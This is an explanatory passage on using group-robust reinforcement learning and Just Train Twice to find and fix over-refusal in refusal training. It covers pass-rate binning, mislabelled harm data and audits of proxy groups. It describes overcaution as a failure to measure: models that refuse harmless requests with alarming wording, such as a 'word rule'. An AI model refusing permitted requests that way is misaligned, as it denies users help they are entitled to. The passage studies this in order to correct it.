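In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each prompt, so its success rate can be measured without generating more. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses that rate to group prompts while training models on mathematics. The method records whether at least one of eight replies was correct, averages this over recent attempts, and sorts prompts into bins by the result. A prompt changes bins only when its average crosses the boundary by a margin, so chance variation does not move it back and forth. An adaptive scheme similar to Group DRO then gives more weight to bins with high losses. For Qwen3 models of three sizes, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher than with ordinary training.

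If a model in refusal training followed the word rule, the 75 exceptions would fall into the hardest bin and leave it as the model improved. But counting a prompt as solved after one success in eight attempts would hide most over-refusal. A model that refuses a harmless question 80% of the time still has an 83% chance of answering it at least once in eight attempts, so the question would land in one of the easiest bins. It would be better to group prompts by their average success rate.

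Wrong labels are more dangerous here than in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. If a harmful request is labelled harmless, each correct refusal counts as a failure, so the request stays in the hardest bin until the model learns to answer it.

Updating the groups frequently may also reduce worst-group accuracy. In a variant of *Just Train Twice* that recomputed the error set during the second round of training, worst-group accuracy on the birds was 88.6% when the set was updated every 50 passes and 77.1% when it was updated every 10. These were image classifiers trained for many passes, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but a developer could easily test less frequent updates.

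### Auditing proxy groups

The analysis in *Just Train Twice* is a useful model for an audit. It compares the error set with true annotations and reports the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group, the share of the worst group that the error set contains, and how much more common the worst group is in the error set than in the full data. A developer can estimate the same figures for refusals by running a word list over the proxy group and having a person check the harm labels.

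These figures can look good even when many labels are wrong. In the example with 5% wrong labels, real exceptions are eight times as common in the error set as in the full data, about the same as on CivilComments, but 39% of the requests in the error set are mislabelled. A second person should therefore check the harm labels in the error set before any retraining, as with the two small groups of annotated data.

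Finding what the proxy group has missed is harder. Exceptions are rare outside the group, so a random sample of the remaining requests would contain few or none. It is more efficient to read only the requests that are labelled harmless and contain alarming words but are not in the proxy group. If there are many of these, the first model has probably memorized them or learned some other rule.

A developer should also repeat the training with random groups of the same sizes. If the random groups work equally well, the improvement came from something other than the inferred groupings, such as stronger regularization or a different balance of harmful and harmless requests. Rebuilding the proxy groups from a second reference model, trained with a different random seed, would show whether they reflect the data or one training run.

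Finally, the test set needs human-annotated groups, because a model can have low error in every proxy group and still fail on a real one. The word rule refuses every harmless request with alarming wording, yet its error was only 7.5% in each of the groups inferred from the meaning rule's mistakes.
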